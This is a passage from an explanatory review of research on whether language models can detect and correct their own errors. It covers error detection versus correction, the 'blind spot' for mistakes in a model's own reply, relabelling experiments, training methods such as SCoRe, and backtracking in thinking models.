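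Zhang used signals from the first answer, including its confidence, to train a separate program that decided whether each answer needed revising. On the reading test, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the program chose raised it to 86.0%. On causal claims, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the program it stayed at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, partly because the surviving records don't confirm that every program was tested on questions separate from those used to develop it.

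### Finding a mistake and fixing it

A model that correctly judges an answer to be wrong still has to find the mistake and fix it. In 2024, Gladys Tyen and colleagues reported that models were poor at finding errors in a chain of reasoning but could often correct them when told where the errors were.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured error detection and correction separately in three older models, using their own wrong solutions to arithmetic problems. GPT-3.5 judged 82% of its wrong solutions to be wrong but corrected only 27%. Claude 3 Haiku judged 10% to be wrong but corrected 29%, so it must have corrected many errors by solving the problem again without first detecting a mistake. GPT-3.5's 82% is hard to interpret because Li didn't measure how often it would have judged a right solution to be wrong.

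Li also had each model guess where its mistake was, then use that guess as a hint to correct the solution. GPT-3.5 corrected 15% of its errors, down from 27%, and Haiku corrected 13%, down from 29%. DeepSeek corrected 8 of its 30 errors, up from 5, but these numbers are too small to draw a conclusion. Tyen and colleagues gave models the true location of the mistake, so these results don't contradict theirs. A wrong guess may lead a model to focus on a step that was correct.

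With up to three rounds of checking and solving again, GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors and Haiku corrected 61%. But Li had the models check only solutions already known to be wrong, so these figures don't show how many right answers the same procedure would have made wrong.

### Errors in a model's own text

A model sometimes leaves an error uncorrected because the error is in its own reply, even though it can recognise the same error in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) showed this by putting the error in both places. If a user asks for 1 + 1 and suggests that the answer is 3, a model explains that it is 2. But if the researcher writes "The answer is 3" into the model's reply and lets it continue, the model may stop without correcting it.

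Tsui compared how often models reached the right answer when an error was in the user's message and when it was in their own reply. Tsui calls the relative drop in the second case the blind spot. For example, a model that drops from 80% to 28% has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that weren't trained to think before answering, and it was 41% for Claude Sonnet 4.

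Tsui had planted these errors or taken them from other solutions, and many were easy to recognise. When Tsui presented errors that models had made themselves as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. So the blind spot probably explains only a small part of why models leave their own mistakes uncorrected. In the other cases, the model may have lacked the knowledge to see the mistake, or presenting it as someone else's may not have been enough to make the model notice it.

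In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted an error, such as "5 × 16 = 96", in a model's own thinking. In some versions, they repeated it as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in a memory file. They then asked the model to check for mistakes and counted how often it explicitly rejected the claim. Llama-3.3-70B never did so when the error appeared only in its own thinking, but did so 87% of the time when the error also appeared as a memory entry. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, repeating the error in at least one of these forms raised the rejection rate significantly, by up to 93 percentage points.

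Besides changing the label, the outside versions repeated the claim on its own near the end of the prompt. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-72B, marking off the claim without any label produced part of the increase, and the label added more. Each combination had only 30 problems. The relabelling didn't improve final answers. The models often worked out the right result without mentioning the error, so an unmentioned mistake doesn't always affect the answer.

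### Training models to correct themselves

Tsui traced the blind spot partly to training data. In several widely used collections of instructions and responses, a typical response contains no words such as "Wait", "However" or "Hmm", which often introduce a correction. Such training data contains few examples of a writer noticing and fixing a mistake. Further training on 5,306 examples of correction reduced the blind spot by 76%.

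Training a model on examples of correction can also teach it to change its answers too often. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models on questions paired with either a right or a wrong first answer, with the correct answer as the target in both cases. Compared with ordinary training on questions and answers, this made models better at both keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones, which changing the prompt had rarely done.

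A model can also learn from its own mistakes. In SCoRe, a method Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, a model attempts a problem twice and reinforcement learning rewards it for the result. The model could learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it, so SCoRe adds a bonus for second attempts that turn a wrong answer into a right one.

Current thinking models do much of their correcting before they answer. While thinking, a model may write "Wait", abandon a line of work and return to an earlier step, which researchers call backtracking. In two collections of training texts written by such models, Tsui found medians of 30 and 170 words that introduce corrections per example, though these texts are also likely to be much longer than ordinary responses.

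Thinking models also seem better at pointing out errors in their own text. In the relabelling study, gpt-oss-20B rejected 77% of the errors planted in its own thinking on arithmetic problems, and Qwen3-30B rejected 53%. Two much larger models that don't think first did worse: Llama-3.3-70B rejected none and Qwen2.5-72B rejected 17%. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which the researchers didn't class as a reasoning model, rejected 67%, so training to think can't be the whole explanation.

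A separate check may correct fewer errors if the model has already corrected itself while thinking. Stav and colleagues suggest this as one reason why Gemini Pro gained little on their reasoning tests, although it also had fewer errors left to fix. Zhang's results for thinking models are mixed. Checking raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's arithmetic score by 6.5 points, but Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 correct ones wrong. About half of Phi's first attempts had reached the length limit before it finished thinking, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of checking completed work.

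A model may write "Wait" because it has noticed an error, but the word can also prompt it to look for one. When Tsui added "Wait" after a planted error, models that normally don't backtrack corrected far more of these errors, and the blind spot shrank by 89%. Because Tsui supplied the word, it wasn't evidence that the models had noticed the errors. Several thinking models, by contrast, continued after a planted error with a word of this kind more often than with anything else. That would be good evidence that they had detected the error if they used such words much less often after correct steps.
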